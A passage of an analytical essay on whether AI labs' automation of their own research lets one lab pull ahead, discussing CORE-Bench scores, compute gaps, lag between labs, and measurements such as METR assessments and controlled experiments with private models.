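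Automation also makes imitation faster. Current models do best when given a clear goal, and reproducing a rival's result is a clearer goal than finding something new. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can rerun the analysis in a published paper, scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly full marks 15 months later, according to Anthropic. The test supplies the paper's code and data, which a secretive rival won't, so the scores only suggest that AI could reproduce a rival's work. A follower that knows roughly what the leader has done could still use thousands of agents to try the likely ways of doing it.

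The leading labs also seem to be automating their research at about the same time. Amodei wrote in September that AI had started to speed up its own development "across the industry". The recent fall in OpenAI's pre-training loss fits this, although a backlog of older improvements may explain much of it. If AI had already given OpenAI or Anthropic a decisive advantage, Google would probably not have come so close to them in autumn 2026.

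Public rankings would miss a lead that existed only in unreleased models. Still, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have strong models and over a million H100-equivalents each, so they are more likely to stay within months of each other. Labs with far fewer chips are more likely to fall behind. At the current doubling time, Chinese labs' average lag of seven months amounts to a nearly fourfold difference in time horizon, and these labs have less compute for their AI researchers to run experiments. The top few labs could therefore move further ahead of the rest while staying close to one another.

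### Observations that would settle it

The most useful data would be when each lab first had a model of a given ability, released or not. If the typical lag between first and second place, measured by those dates, rose from seven weeks to several months, the leader would be pulling away. If the lag stayed the same while the capability gap grew, that would fit labs automating their research at about the same time. Release dates can't distinguish these cases, but evaluators with access to unreleased models could.

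METR could repeat its assessment of Anthropic at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If all three labs had sped up about twofold, that would suggest a shared acceleration. If Anthropic's rivals were only 1.2 times as fast as before, Anthropic would probably be gaining on them. METR would have to use the same test scores and base period at each lab, because its estimate for Anthropic alone ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis.

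A lab could run an experiment to measure how much it gains by keeping its best model private. It would randomly assign similar research projects to teams using that model and teams using its best released model, with equal compute. If the teams with the private model finished in half the time, delaying a release would be a powerful way to get ahead, but if they finished only 5% sooner, rivals would lose little by waiting. Giving some teams twice as many chips would show whether compute was limiting them more than model quality.

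Outsiders may learn late how capable a lab's models are at automating research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by 15 July, almost four months earlier. At the current rate, models' time horizons can double in that time.
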